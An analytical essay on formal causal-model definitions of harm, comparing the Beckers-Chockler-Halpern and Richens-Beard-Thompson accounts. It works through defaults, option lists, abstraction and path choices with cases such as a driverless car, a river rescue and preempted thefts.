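An experiment by Knobe and Fraser separates the two senses. A receptionist keeps pens on her desk. Administrative assistants are allowed to take them and professors are not, but both usually do. One morning Professor Smith and an assistant each take a pen, and later the receptionist has none left when she needs to write down an important message. On a scale from −3 to 3, participants gave an average rating of 2.2 to the claim that the professor caused the problem and −1.2 to the claim that the assistant did. Both groups usually took pens, so the difference must come from the rule. When other researchers repeated the experiment on a scale from 1 to 7, the averages were 4.05 for the professor and 2.51 for the assistant. When professors were allowed to take pens, the averages were 3.0 and 3.53. Participants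 rated causation, not harm, but the BCH definition includes a causal test, so a similar effect on harm would not be surprising.

*Combining Probabilistic, Causal, and Normative Reasoning in CP-logic* (2015) finds Halpern and Hitchcock's treatment of normality inadequate and introduces a separate notion of norms. The following table shows why a modeller might want to separate normality from norms. It gives the verdict on each action under three sources for the default. Both definitions of harm give the same verdicts. In the last two rows, the customer has already paid.

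| Action | What usually happens | The person's previous state | What the person is owed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Batman keeps the clubs | No harm | No harm | No harm |
| Batman gives his caddy no clubs this season | Harm | No harm | Debatable |
| A customer leaves an American waiter no tip | Harm | No harm | Debatable |
| A reliable shop withholds prepaid clubs | Harm | No harm | Harm |
| A shop that seldom delivers withholds prepaid clubs | No harm | No harm | Harm |

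A statistical default handles the last row awkwardly, because it lets people escape responsibility by being unreliable. Halpern and Hitchcock consider a similar case, in which a neighbour known to be unreliable has agreed to water the flowers. They suspect that she is no less to blame, but that people would see her as less of a cause.

Setting the default at a person's previous state requires no view about customs or duties, so it seems the most objective choice. *What it means for an event to harm* develops a version of the causal account with this historical baseline. The baseline gives the wrong answer for the American waiter, who had no tip before the meal and has none after it. It is also ambiguous when a person's state is already changing. Beckers and colleagues imagine a hospital that could save five dying patients by killing Billy, a healthy passer-by, for his organs. They set the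 default at everyone's current state of health and conclude that leaving Billy alone harms nobody.

This is a mistake by their own formula. The five patients are alive now and will die without Billy's organs, which leaves them worse off than they currently are. If Billy's health has a utility of 1, each patient's current life 0.3 and death 0, then leaving Billy alone causes a total harm of 1.5 and killing him causes a harm of 1. The formula gives the intended answer only if the default for the patients is the course their illness was already taking, which ends in death. Halpern and Hitchcock say the default for a physical system can be either the absence of change or the way the system would develop if undisturbed, like a body that keeps moving at a steady speed.

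Halpern and Hitchcock observe that a norm such as "don't cause problems" can't help us identify causes, because we have to know what caused the problem before we can tell who violated the norm. For the same reason, a doctor's duty to do no harm can't provide the default in a definition of harm. The modeller needs a duty that doesn't mention harm, such as following a particular guideline or delivering goods that a customer has bought.

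The choice of defaults still isn't arbitrary. Halpern and Hitchcock say that a lawyer who argues that a defendant caused some harm has to defend the defaults behind the argument, and an opponent can criticise them. Their earlier paper, *Actual causation and the art of modeling* (2011), similarly argues that no set of variables is uniquely correct, but some choices lead to inaccurate or misleading models. *Appropriate Causal Models and the Stability of Causation* (2014) warns that modellers can abuse this freedom. Beckers and colleagues know of no comparable discussion of default utilities.

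### Between harm and benefit

A custom is often a range, like the usual price of a child's birthday gift. Beckers and colleagues let the default be an interval from d_h to d_b. Their formula for harm then changes only by replacing d with d_h, and a matching formula measures benefit upwards from d_b.

Suppose customers who pay a $100 bill normally leave between $15 and $20, so the interval runs from 0.15 to 0.20. If a customer could have left any amount up to $30:

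- a tip of $10 causes a harm of 0.05;
- a tip of $17 causes neither harm nor benefit;
- a tip of $25 causes a benefit of 0.05.

The waiter is better off with $20 than with $15, but the extra $5 doesn't count as a benefit. So when the default is an interval, benefit minus harm no longer equals the change in utility, though it does under the RBT definition.

The interval requires the modeller to choose a second number, d_b. Moving d_b from 0.20 to 0.25 changes no label in a data set labelled only "harmful" or "harmless", so such a data set contains no evidence about its value. To find out whether a network uses an interval, a researcher would also need labels for benefit.

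### An experiment on shifting reference levels

Beckers and colleagues cite one experiment as evidence that people's default depends on context. In Rigoli, Rutledge and colleagues (2016), *The influence of contextual reward statistics on risk preference*, 21 people made repeated choices between a guaranteed sum of money and a gamble with an equal chance of twice that sum or nothing. The guaranteed sum ranged from £1 to £5 in some blocks of trials and from £2 to £6 in others. Participants saw the range on a screen before each block.

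The researchers contrasted two theories. If people judge rewards against a reference level, a given sum should seem smaller in the high-value blocks, just as the same dish may seem worse in a good restaurant than in a bad one. If people instead combine each reward with their expectations, the sum should seem larger in those blocks.

On average, participants gambled equally often in both kinds of block, even for sums that appeared in both. The block's effect showed up only when the researchers took individual preferences into account. People who gambled more as the sums rose also gambled more on a given sum when it was large for its block, while people who preferred to gamble on small sums gambled more on it when it was small for its block. In the best-fitting model, the researchers subtracted a fixed amount from every sum in the high-value blocks, and this amount was positive across participants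 (p = 0.042). The effect appeared within the first 20 trials of a new block, so people seem to have adjusted as soon as they saw the range.

This is modest evidence that the reference level moves with context, because the sample was small and the p-value was close to the usual threshold. The study also involved no harm, since the worst result on any trial was to win nothing. Rigoli and colleagues attribute the shift to a change in how people value money. Beckers and colleagues reply that a change in the default utility would explain it equally well, and they call for experiments to distinguish the two explanations.

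### A constant or a variable

To test a network against either definition, a researcher has to write the default into the high-level model as a constant or a variable.

If d is a constant, the modeller uses the same number for every story. This assumes that the network applies a single standard everywhere, and it leaves no separate default to look for among the activations. A constant also can't make leaving no tip harmful in the United States but harmless in Europe. If d is above zero, leaving no tip is harmful in both places, and if d is zero, it is harmless in both. The modeller could avoid this by splitting the outcome "no tip" into "no tip where the waiter expected one" and "no tip where he didn't", with a different utility for each, but that only moves the default into the outcome variable.

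With a variable, the model has an equation that computes the default from other facts in the story. In the restaurant, it might return 0.2 if the country is the United States and 0 otherwise. This is closer to what Beckers and colleagues have in mind, but it commits the modeller to much more:

- a list of the facts that matter, such as country, past gifts, payments and promises;
- a rule for cases in which they conflict, such as prepaid clubs from a shop that seldom delivers;
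- the claim that the network works out a standard of comparison before it reaches a verdict.

Whether the default is a utility or an action also matters. A default utility is a number, so the modeller has to put tips, golf clubs and allergic reactions on one scale. A default action needs no common scale, but "hand over the clubs" means nothing in a restaurant, so default actions are hard to use in any test that swaps defaults between stories.

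If all the stories in a data set come from American restaurants, the default is the same in every story, so a model that treats it as a constant gives the same answers as one that treats it as a variable. To tell the two models apart, the researcher needs stories that differ only in their default, such as a story about an unpaid tip in Chicago and the same story set in a European city where waiters don't expect a tip.

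## A crashing car and a river rescue: which options and outcomes the model lists

The BCH definition compares what happened with every other option in the causal model, so the modeller must choose a list of options as well as a default. Beckers and colleagues illustrate this with a driverless car that detects a stationary vehicle 8 seconds before a collision. The car could alert its driver, Bob, but its designers assumed that a driver needs 10 seconds to take over. It steers into the safety fence instead, which injures Bob much less severely than hitting the vehicle would have. Bob claims that the car harmed him, and that after an alert he could have swerved around the vehicle and escaped unhurt.

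### Two options or three

The manufacturer limited the car to two options in such cases: do nothing (F = 0) or drive into the fence (F = 1). The equations are:

- F = C, where C is 1 if a stationary vehicle is ahead.
- FH = F. The car hits the fence if it steers into it.
- CH = 1 if C = 1 and FH = 0, and otherwise CH = 0. The car hits the vehicle unless it hits the fence.
- O is 0.5 if FH = 1, 0 if only CH = 1, and 1 if both are 0. Bob's utility equals O.

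In the actual context C = 1, so F = 1, FH = 1, CH = 0 and O = 0.5. If the default utility is 1 (Bob unhurt), H1 holds. For H2, we switch F to 0 and hold CH at its actual value of 0. The car then hits nothing and O = 1, so steering into the fence harms Bob. But if we switch F to 0 and hold nothing fixed, the car hits the vehicle and O = 0. That is worse than 0.5, so H3 fails and the harm is not strict.

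Doing nothing would have strictly harmed Bob, since the fence was the better option. Beckers and colleagues point out that whenever an event harms someone but not strictly, the alternative would have strictly harmed them. The manufacturer can therefore admit the harm and argue that it was justified.

Bob's model has a third option, F = 2, in which the car alerts him. If he is right about his driving, this option leads to O = 1 with nothing held fixed, so the harm is strict. If he is wrong, an alert leads to the same crash as doing nothing, so the harm is not strict even with the third option. Bob and the manufacturer may therefore disagree about which options to list, what an alert would have achieved, or both.

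| Model | Harm | Strict harm |
|---|---|---|
| Two options, no variable for hitting the vehicle | No | No |
| Two options, with that variable | Yes | No |
| Three options, alert comes too late | Yes | No |
| Three options, alert works | Yes | Yes |

The last two rows also include the variable for hitting the vehicle. The formula in *Quantifying Harm* leaves out H3, so it gives 0.5 in each of the last three rows. A network that computes only the amount of harm would therefore not reflect Bob's extra option.

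Adding an option can create BCH harm but never remove it, because H2 requires only one better alternative. A shorter list of options therefore favors anyone accused of harm. In another of the paper's examples, the Joker sprays tear gas in one of Batman's eyes. He would otherwise have sprayed both, but he could also have left Batman alone. Beckers and colleagues list all three options and conclude that he harms Batman. The Joker's determination to hurt Batman doesn't remove the harmless option from the list. By the same reasoning, the manufacturer's own programming shouldn't remove "alert" when we judge the manufacturer.

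Under the RBT definition, adding an option doesn't change the harm unless that option becomes the default action, so the dispute over which options to list becomes one about which action is the default. Without path restrictions, the car's harm is zero if the default is to do nothing and 0.5 if the default is an alert that works.

### Betty's broken arm

Betty is drowning in a fast-moving river. Veronica pulls her out by the arm, accidentally breaking it. The philosopher Seana Shiffrin, who devised the case, thinks the rescue harms Betty because Veronica could have pulled her out without breaking her arm.

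Let P be 0 if Veronica does nothing, 1 if she rescues Betty and breaks her arm, and 2 if she rescues her without injury. Beckers and colleagues think reasonable people might disagree about whether P = 2 is possible. If the model omits P = 2, the only alternative to the broken arm is drowning, so the rescue does no harm whatever the default. If the model includes P = 2, whether the rescue harms Betty depends on the default. Suppose her utility is 0 if she drowns, 0.8 if she survives with a broken arm and 1 if she survives unhurt. With a default of 1, the rescue strictly harms her, by 0.2. With a default of 0, it does no harm. Beckers and colleagues find a default of 0 defensible because getting out alive is presumably all that matters to Betty.

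The word "accidentally" suggests another model, perhaps one in which Veronica could choose only whether to grab the arm, and luck determined whether it broke. The unlucky grip then harms Betty if the default is 1, but the decision to rescue her does not, because she would still drown without it.

An annotator might label the rescue harmless because no gentler rescue was possible, or because survival was the standard. An interchange intervention could distinguish these reasons if the high-level model treats the default as a variable. Copying in a default of 1 from another story changes the prediction to "harmful" if the model lists a rescue without injury. Otherwise, the prediction stays "harmless".

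### One variable for the whole outcome

Betty's outcome combines two facts, whether she lives and whether her arm breaks. The BCH packaging rule puts both into O, so nobody can intervene on one without the other. Suppose instead that each fact had its own variable and Veronica's only options were the rough rescue and no rescue. We could then hold "Betty lives" at its actual value and switch to no rescue. Betty would be alive with an unbroken arm, so with a default of 1 the rescue would count as harming her. Putting both facts into O prevents this comparison with an outcome that neither option could have produced, in which Betty survives without being pulled out.

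In *Counterfactual Harm*, Richens, Beard and Thompson are unsure what the rule permits. They write that ruling out actions that affect several variables would be a strong limitation. It would also leave the BCH definition with no use for contingencies, although BCH apply them to cases of preemption. Richens and colleagues therefore assume that the definition allows all contingencies.

The car example answers part of this complaint. FH and CH are effects of the car's action, but they lie outside O, so a modeller can hold CH fixed. However, the modeller also decides what the outcome includes, and this can change the verdict. If the modeller describes Bob's possible outcomes as "injured by the fence", "injured by the vehicle" and "unhurt", then what the car hits becomes part of O. The modeller can then no longer hold CH at 0, and with two options the car's action no longer counts as harm.

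The packaging rule also limits interchange interventions. A high-level model taken directly from the BCH definition has only one outcome variable, so a researcher can swap only complete outcomes. A network might store "alive" and "arm broken" in separate places, but the researcher couldn't use the model to predict the effect of swapping one without the other. For example, copying "arm broken" into a story in which Betty drowns would produce a combination that isn't one of the three listed outcomes. To test the two facts separately, the researcher would have to add both as variables to the model of the network's computation and give every combination a utility. The rule would still forbid holding one of them fixed when judging harm.

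### Judging harm in a smaller model

Checking every alternative and contingency is impractical in a large model, since 30 variables give more than a billion contingencies. Beckers and colleagues suggest that a policymaker with a large model could first abstract it to one with a few variables and then judge harm in the smaller model. They cite work on causal abstraction for this step but don't show that the smaller model gives the same verdict as the original.

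That work includes *Abstracting Causal Models*, in which Beckers and Halpern (2018) define several kinds of abstraction. They expect *constructive abstraction* to be the most useful in practice. The modeller sorts the large model's variables into groups and replaces each group with a single variable. As before, intervening and then translating must give the same result as translating and then intervening. They warn against merging settings that lead to different outcomes. For example, a modeller shouldn't replace three variables with their sum if two settings with the same sum have different effects.

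We can test the suggestion on the car by merging "alert" and "do nothing" into one option, "don't steer into the fence". If Bob is right that an alert would have worked, then with a vehicle ahead, doing nothing gives O = 0 and an alert gives O = 1, so the merged option would have to produce both. No equation can do that, so no exact abstraction keeps the two outcomes separate. The manufacturer therefore can't defend the two-option model as a simplification of Bob's.

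Weaker kinds of abstraction leave a loophole, though, because they have to work only for a list of *allowed* interventions, which Beckers and Halpern describe as those "we care about for some reason or other". In one of their examples, a model of an election replaces 99 individual votes with the totals for three groups. This works because the allowed interventions change only which advertisements run, not how any one person votes. *Approximate Causal Abstraction* (2019) explains that such a list keeps only the interventions that can be abstracted. If the manufacturer leaves "alert" off the list, the merged model passes, because only "do nothing" has to match. But Bob and the manufacturer disagree about whether "alert" belongs on the list.

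The rescue example fails in a different way. Let P′ be 1 for either kind of rescue and 0 for none, and let O′ be 1 if Betty lives and 0 if she drowns. The equation O′ = P′ gives the right result for all three original options, and direct interventions on the outcome also match, so the small model is an exact constructive abstraction of the large one. But with a default of 1, the rough rescue harms Betty in the large model and not in the small one, where the only alternative is that she drowns.

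The harm disappears because O′ = 1 combines outcomes with utilities of 0.8 and 1. Merging can also create harm. If the default is 0.5, a broken arm alone doesn't count as harm. But the rough rescue becomes harmful if the modeller merges "drowns" with "survives with a broken arm", merges the matching options, and gives the combined outcome a utility of 0.

Beckers and Halpern accept that what counts as an inessential difference is partly "in the eye of the beholder". For judging harm, a difference in utility is essential. This suggests adding the condition that a modeller may merge outcomes only if they have equal utility. If the default varies with context, merged contexts must also share a default. Otherwise, a model could combine American and European restaurants and lose the difference in what waiters expect.

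Under these conditions, any harm in the small model is also harm in the large model, at least when the action is a single variable in both. Suppose the small model shows harm because some alternative leads to a better outcome while certain variables keep their actual values. With an exact abstraction, matching interventions on the large model lead to an outcome with the same utility, so the large model shows harm too.

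But the small model can still miss harm, even when it merges no outcomes. Combining FH, CH and O in the two-option car model into one variable that records all three values gives another exact constructive abstraction. But CH can then no longer be held fixed on its own, so Bob no longer counts as harmed.

Equal utility is therefore enough when the verdict doesn't depend on a contingency. It is also enough for the RBT definition in a fixed context, provided that utility depends only on the outcome and the modeller doesn't restrict the paths. Otherwise, a modeller who wants to preserve BCH verdicts has to keep the variables needed for contingencies, and finding them involves much of the work that abstraction was supposed to avoid.

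In *Appropriate Causal Models and the Stability of Causation*, Halpern studies the opposite process, adding detail to a model. He proves that adding variables one at a time can make a causal verdict alternate between yes and no forever, even if the relations among the old variables never change. His proof uses an earlier definition of causation, in which contingency variables can take values they didn't actually have. The BCH definition requires actual values, so a contingency that shows causation in the small model still shows it after variables are added. The verdict on a single event can therefore change at most once, from no to yes.

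Halpern also shows that non-causes stay non-causes if we exclude worlds in which a new variable violates its own equation, as less normal than the actual world. Excluding these worlds would remove the harm to Bob in the two-option model, because the contingency involves a car that does nothing, a vehicle in its path and no collision. But it would also mean that Suzy's throw doesn't cause the bottle to break, under the definition of causation that the BCH definition uses. Halpern calls the assumption "clearly quite a strong one".

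### Advice on choosing variables

In *Actual causation and the art of modeling*, Halpern and Hitchcock argue that the values a variable needs depend on the other variables in the model. Suppose a front door is stuck and opens only with a solid push. A model of the door needs only two values for the push: solid push or not. If the house also has an alarm that any push sets off, the model needs three: no push, a normal push and a solid push. By the same reasoning, once Betty's arm is part of the outcome, a model that allows both kinds of rescue should give them separate values.

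Dong makes a similar point about ambiguous interventions in *Well-Defined Interventions and Causal Variable Choice*, using the example of total cholesterol, which combines a type that protects against heart disease with one that promotes it. Two patients with the same total can face very different risks, so the effect of changing the total is ambiguous. Total cholesterol may still be suitable for studying another health outcome. Likewise, the merged rescue option has an unambiguous effect on Betty's survival but an ambiguous effect on her arm. The modeller therefore has to decide which outcomes matter before choosing which options to separate.

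Some researchers think an ambiguous variable can still be used. *Does Obesity Shorten Life?* responds to the argument that obesity has no well-defined effect on mortality because the effect depends on whether people lose weight through diet or exercise. It replies that a hypothetical, minimal intervention that changes obesity defines the effect. In the car example, the minimal way of not steering into the fence might be to do nothing. That interpretation would make the merged option usable, but it would favour the manufacturer without explaining why the alert should be ignored.

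*A Model-Based Approach to the Problem of Variable Choice* (Rice, 2024) lists seven criteria that the philosopher James Woodward proposed for choosing variables. Three of them favour variables that have unambiguous effects, that people can manipulate independently, and whose relationships are as close to deterministic as possible. The first and third count against merging "alert" with "do nothing", but the merged rescue model meets all three because every rescue leads to survival. Woodward designed the criteria for causal explanation, and Rice objects that they offer little help to modellers with other aims. Judging harm is arguably such an aim, because it requires utilities as well as causes. Rice's own approach starts from the available data and modelling techniques, but a story that doesn't mention a gentler rescue provides no data on whether one was possible.

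Franklin-Hall (2016) goes further in *High-Level Explanation and the Interventionist's 'Variables Problem'*, arguing that Woodward's theory of explanation lacks effective constraints on variables. McDonald replies to a related objection in *The Proportionality of Common Sense Causal Claims* by identifying two constraints the theory already assumes, exhaustivity and exclusivity. Roughly, a variable's values should cover all possibilities, and no two should hold at once. Exhaustivity seems to support Bob, whose list is longer, but only if an alert counts as a possibility for a car whose manufacturer ruled it out.

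## Preempted, prevented and repaid losses: which causal routes count

An action sometimes changes which other dangers a person faces. A thief may stop a worse thief from stealing, or a heart attack may kill a man just before a cannonball would have. Whether such an event counts as harm depends on whether the comparison includes these effects. Under the BCH definition, any contingency that leads to a better outcome is enough for the comparison, while under RBT the modeller chooses which causal paths to include.

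### A heart attack and a cannonball

Beckers and colleagues take their main example of preemption from Bradley. In it, Batman dies of a heart attack a millisecond before a flaming cannonball hits his body. The cannonball would have killed him if he had still been alive.

Let H be 1 if Batman has a heart attack, C be 1 if the cannonball hits him, and D be 1 if he dies. All three are 1 in the actual context. Setting H to 0 leaves D at 1, because the cannonball then kills him. Batman would have been no better off without the heart attack, so on the comparative account the heart attack did not harm him.

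Beckers and colleagues add two variables. S is 1 if the heart attack kills him, and K is 1 if the cannonball does. The equations are:

- S = H.
- K = 1 if C = 1 and S = 0. Otherwise K = 0.
- D = 1 if S = 1 or K = 1. Otherwise D = 0.

K is actually 0, since Batman was already dead when the cannonball arrived. AC2 lets the modeller hold K at 0 while switching H to 0, and Batman then lives, so if the default is being alive, the heart attack harms him. The harm is also strict, because death by cannonball is no worse than death by heart attack. The cannonball does not harm him, because switching C to 0 leaves him dead whatever the modeller holds fixed.

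As with Suzy's and Billy's rocks, this works only because the model includes a variable for which threat struck. In a courtroom example from *Actual causation and the art of modeling*, that variable is the side of the victim's body that the bullet entered, and it shows which of two suspects fired the bullet.

The same analysis covers a case that Beckers and colleagues consider more realistic. A military drone bombs a camp that turns out to hold refugees, whom a nearby rebel group was about to kill. The refugees would have died either way, but the bombing still harms them.

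Some philosophers have tried to solve the problem within the comparative account by appealing to plural harm, an idea that goes back to Derek Parfit. On this view, several events can together harm someone even if none of them does so alone. The heart attack and the cannonball together left Batman worse off, since he would have lived if neither had happened. The paper *Plural harm* argues that the best-known version, by Neil Feit, and a more recent one by Magnus Jedenheim Edling are both fatally flawed. Even if the idea worked, it would not imply that the heart attack harmed Batman and the cannonball didn't.

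### A robbery with a second robber waiting

*Counterfactual Harm*, by Richens, Beard and Thompson, solves a parallel case by choosing which causal paths count. Alice robs Bob of his golf clubs, and Eve would have robbed him a moment later if Alice hadn't. A is 1 if Alice robs him, and E is 1 if Eve does. Eve robs Bob exactly when Alice doesn't, so E = 1 − A. Bob keeps his clubs only if A and E are both 0. His utility is 1 with the clubs and 0 without them.

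The default action is that Alice doesn't rob Bob. If the modeller includes every path, setting A to 0 changes E to 1, so Bob loses his clubs to Eve and the harm is zero. Richens and colleagues instead block the arrow from A to E. Eve then still does nothing, as in the actual case, so Bob keeps his clubs and the harm is 1. They argue that calling the robbery harmful is a claim about its direct effect on Bob, apart from its effect on Eve.

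Blocking that arrow has the same effect as holding E at 0 in a BCH contingency, so the two definitions agree about this robbery.

### A thief and a shot with the same equations

Richens and colleagues then present two stories that have the same equations but seem to call for different verdicts.

In one example, Bob has $2. Alice is stalking him in a market when she notices Eve, a more effective thief, stalking him too. Alice moves first and steals $1. Eve would have stolen both dollars, but she can't rob Bob once he is on his guard.

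In the other example, Eve has captured Bob and is about to torture him to death. Alice is too far away to stop Eve, but she can shoot Bob. She does, and he dies painlessly.

For both stories, let E be 1 if Eve is present and A be 1 if Alice acts. AB is 1 if Alice's theft or shot succeeds, and EB is 1 if Eve robs or tortures Bob. On a scale from 0 to 1, the model is:

- A = E.
- AB = A.
- EB = 1 if E = 1 and AB = 0. Otherwise EB = 0.
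- Bob's utility is 0.5 if AB = 1, 0 if only EB = 1, and 1 if both are 0.

Eve is present, so Bob ends up with 0.5. Without Alice's action, he would have ended up with 0. If the modeller removes Alice's action and also blocks the arrow from AB to EB, so that Eve still does nothing, Bob ends up with 1.

Richens and colleagues think that the theft harms Bob and the shot doesn't, so they block the path for the theft, which gives a harm of 0.5, and include every path for the shot, which gives zero. They include the effect on Eve in the comparison for the shot because it was Alice's reason for firing. They add that the shot is still directly harmful, and that whether Alice harmed Bob depends on which kind of harm is meant.

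Neither paper works out the BCH verdicts on this pair, but they follow from the definition. If the default is 1 in both stories, holding EB at 0 gives a better outcome, so both the theft and the shot harm Bob by 0.5. Neither is strict harm, because he would have been worse off if Alice had done nothing. The example of the driverless car that steers into a fence to avoid a stationary vehicle has the same equations with the variables renamed.

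The modeller can get different verdicts for the two stories by keeping the default at 1 for the theft and lowering it to 0.5 for the shot, on the grounds that a painless death was the best Bob could hope for. Only the theft is then harmful. But the default applies to Bob's utility, whoever affects it, so lowering it also changes the verdict on Eve. Her presence is a but-for cause of his death, since Alice would not have fired otherwise. Eve therefore harms him by 0.5 when the default is 1. If the default is 0.5, his utility is no longer below it, so Eve does him no harm even though she captured him in order to torture him to death.

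A better way to separate them within the BCH framework is to test the theft for harm and the shot for strict harm. Alice then harms Bob only by robbing him, and Eve harms him in both stories. But the modeller must then choose a notion of harm for each story, much as Richens and colleagues choose paths.

The BCH definition also has the odd consequence that Alice can strictly harm Bob by not robbing him. If she leaves his money alone and Eve takes both dollars, Bob's utility is 0, but it would have been 0.5 if Alice had robbed him. Under the RBT definition, with "don't rob him" as the default, Alice does no harm.

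### The drowning soldier and the disobedient spy

Richens and colleagues use the case of a drowning soldier to argue that the BCH definition implies harm where there is none. The soldier's officer has a duty to help him if he can. One enemy sharpshooter will shoot the soldier if the officer attempts a rescue, and another will shoot him if the officer doesn't. The officer stays on the bank, and the second sharpshooter kills the soldier.

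Let R be 1 if the officer attempts a rescue. The equations for the shots are S₁ = R and S₂ = 1 − R, and the soldier lives only if R = 1 and neither sharpshooter fires. A rescue attempt would have failed because the first sharpshooter would have fired. But the modeller can hold S₁ at its actual value of 0 and switch R to 1. S₂ then becomes 0 as well, so neither sharpshooter fires and the soldier lives. The second sharpshooter harms the soldier only if the default is above the utility of death, and with any such default the officer also strictly harms him.

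Under the RBT definition, with a rescue attempt as the default, there are four ways to block or keep the arrows from the officer to the sharpshooters. The harm is zero if neither arrow is blocked, if both are, or if only the arrow to S₂ is. The harm is 1 if only the arrow to S₁ is blocked, but Richens and colleagues see no reason to ask about that case. The BCH definition requires only one such contingency, so it counts the officer's decision as harm.

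Beckers and colleagues reply with a simpler case of the same kind. An officer decides whether to order two soldiers to shoot a potential enemy. One soldier is loyal and will obey, while the other is a spy who will do the opposite. Whatever the officer decides, one of the soldiers kills the victim.

If the officer gives the order, the loyal soldier shoots. If we hold the spy's inaction fixed and remove the order, the victim survives, so the order is an actual cause of the death. If the officer gives no order, the spy shoots. If we hold the loyal soldier's inaction fixed and add the order, the victim survives, so withholding the order is also an actual cause. Beckers and colleagues find the first verdict unproblematic and the second far less plausible, although the two cases have the same structure with the soldiers' roles exchanged.

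They conclude that actual causation is "not yet a fully solved problem". They mention that one could appeal to the normative difference between ordering a shooting and not ordering one, but they set the issue aside because it isn't specific to harm. That diagnosis is fair, but it doesn't help someone applying the definition, since any mistake about causation leads to a mistake about harm. *Causality Without Causal Models* continues work on the underlying definition of causation, generalising it to other kinds of model and to causes that involve beliefs or disjunctions.

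Modellers can sometimes avoid an unwanted verdict by rejecting a variable. In a standard example, an engineer throws a switch that sends a train down the left track instead of the right, and the tracks rejoin before the station. If the model has a separate variable for whether the train is on each track, holding "on the right track" at 0 makes throwing the switch a cause of the train's arrival. Halpern and Hitchcock object that these variables aren't independent, because a train can't be on both tracks at once. They prefer variables for whether each track is blocked. With those variables, throwing the switch is not a cause under Halpern's later definition, because both tracks are actually clear. This remedy doesn't work for the officer example, because two soldiers can act independently.

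The RBT definition can handle both versions of the officer's choice with a single query that uses "give no order" as the default action and blocks the path to the spy. Giving the order then causes a harm of 1, and giving no order causes none because it is the default. If the modeller does not block the path, ordering the shooting also counts as causing no harm.

### The theft that a colleague repays

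With their other example, Richens and colleagues try to show that the BCH definition can also miss harm. Bob has $1. Alice hacks his credit card and steals $K, and his colleague Eve takes pity on him and gives him $K, so he ends up with $1 again. Richens and colleagues argue that one person's kindness shouldn't cancel the harm another person did.

With utility measured in dollars, the calculation using Beckers and colleagues' own formula is as follows:

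1. The actual utility is 1.
2. The best alternative keeps Eve's gift at $K and removes the theft, which gives Bob 1 + K.
3. The harm is max(0, min(d, 1 + K) − 1).

If the default d is 1, the amount Bob started with, the harm is zero. If K = 1, a default of 1.5 gives a harm of 0.5 and a default of 2 gives a harm of 1. For the harm to equal the amount stolen, d must be at least 1 + K, so it has to rise with the size of the theft. Richens and colleagues reasonably object that Bob's default shouldn't depend on how much Alice decides to take.

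The printed formula has a misplaced bracket that would hide this problem. With d = 1, the printed formula gives the smaller of 1 and K, so the harm from any theft of up to $1 would equal the amount stolen, and there would be no counterexample.

Under the RBT definition, the theft causes no harm if the modeller includes every path, because Eve would not have given Bob anything if Alice hadn't robbed him. If the modeller blocks the path from the theft to Eve's gift, the harm is K.

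Beckers and colleagues accept that the theft doesn't harm Bob, since he is fully reimbursed and never finds out. They think calling it harmful confuses harm with blame. But their framework also implies that Eve's gift doesn't benefit Bob, because it only brings him up to the default. This is harder to accept, and the reluctance doesn't seem to come from confusing benefit with praise.

A modeller could avoid the dispute by measuring Bob's outcome just after the theft, when he has 1 − K. With a default of 1, the theft then harms him by K. So the verdict also depends on when the outcome is measured, and neither definition specifies when that should be.

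### Can one rule choose the paths?

Beckers and colleagues object that choosing paths gives an RBT modeller an extra degree of freedom "to tailor the results obtained", and ask for a principled way to choose them. Richens and colleagues reply that paths, like the default action, are ordinary inputs that researchers also have to choose when they estimate a treatment's effect.

Richens and colleagues' one guideline is to leave out paths that run through other people's actions when testing whether an action is harmful in itself. For all eight cases, the table gives the RBT amount under this guideline, the RBT amount with every path included, and the BCH amount. The intuitive verdicts are the ones suggested in the papers that discuss the cases, although Beckers and colleagues reject some of them. The default utility is 1 throughout.

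| Case | Intuitive verdict | BCH | RBT, all paths | RBT, no paths through other people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart attack before the cannonball | Harm | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Alice robs Bob before Eve can | Harm | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Theft of $1 forestalls a worse theft | Harm | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Shot spares Bob from torture | No harm | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Officer doesn't attempt a rescue | No harm | 1 | 0 | 0 |
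| Theft of $K, later repaid | Harm | 0 | 0 | K |
| Officer orders the shooting | Harm | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Officer gives no order | No harm | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The guideline fails in three cases. It doesn't apply to the cannonball, which isn't a person's action. It counts the merciful shot as harmful. It also doesn't count the officer who orders a shooting as harming the victim, because he can do so only through his soldiers. The BCH definition conflicts with intuition in four cases, but each side chose these problem cases to make a point, so the totals are weak evidence of how either definition would do on ordinary stories.

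The charge of tailoring therefore has some merit, because Richens and colleagues get the verdict they want in every case they discuss only by choosing paths case by case. Beckers and colleagues have less freedom here because they search every contingency, but that search causes problems in the cases of the drowning soldier and the officer who gives no order.

In a fixed context, a modeller can always reproduce the effects of AC2 with path choices by blocking every arrow into each contingency variable. Beckers and colleagues say it isn't clear whether path choices can always do this. Contingencies can't always reproduce the effects of path choices. For example, a modeller can block the direct arrow from a drug to a patient's health and keep only the path through side effects, but no contingency does this unless the model has an extra variable along the direct route.

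*Path-specific harm decomposition* (Yan, Frauen and colleagues, 2026) divides the harm of a treatment into a direct part and an indirect part that runs through a *mediator*, such as a drug's toxicity, and measures each part by the share of people it makes worse off. In the paper's example, a drug directly harms half the population but helps them by the same amount through the mediator, and the reverse is true for the other half. Each path therefore harms 50% of people, but the total harm is zero because nobody is worse off overall.

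Yan and colleagues measure direct harm by holding the mediator at the value it would have had without the treatment, whereas Richens and colleagues hold it at its actual value. In the robbery with Eve waiting, Eve would have robbed Bob if Alice hadn't, so Yan and colleagues compare Bob robbed by both women with Bob robbed by Eve alone. He has no clubs in either case, so the direct harm is zero. The indirect and total harms are also zero, so Yan and colleagues find no harm in a robbery that Richens and colleagues count as a direct harm of 1.

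### The argument from identical structure

The theft and the shot illustrate a general limit. A definition of harm that takes only the equations, the context and the utilities as input must give the same verdict on any two stories that share all three. If the verdicts should differ, the definition needs another input that differs between the stories.

Halpern and Hitchcock argue that people can judge causation differently in two stories with the same equations. In the first, lightning strikes a forest while an arsonist drops a match, and either would have started a fire. In the second, an assassin decides at the last minute not to poison a victim's coffee, but a bodyguard has put an antidote in it anyway. The victim survives if there is no poison or there is an antidote, so the equations match those of the fire. People readily call the lightning a cause of the fire, but most would not say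 that the antidote caused the victim to survive. Two definitions of causation each treat the stories alike. Under the definition in their paper, each event is a cause in both stories, while under Halpern's 2015 definition, only the two events together are a cause.

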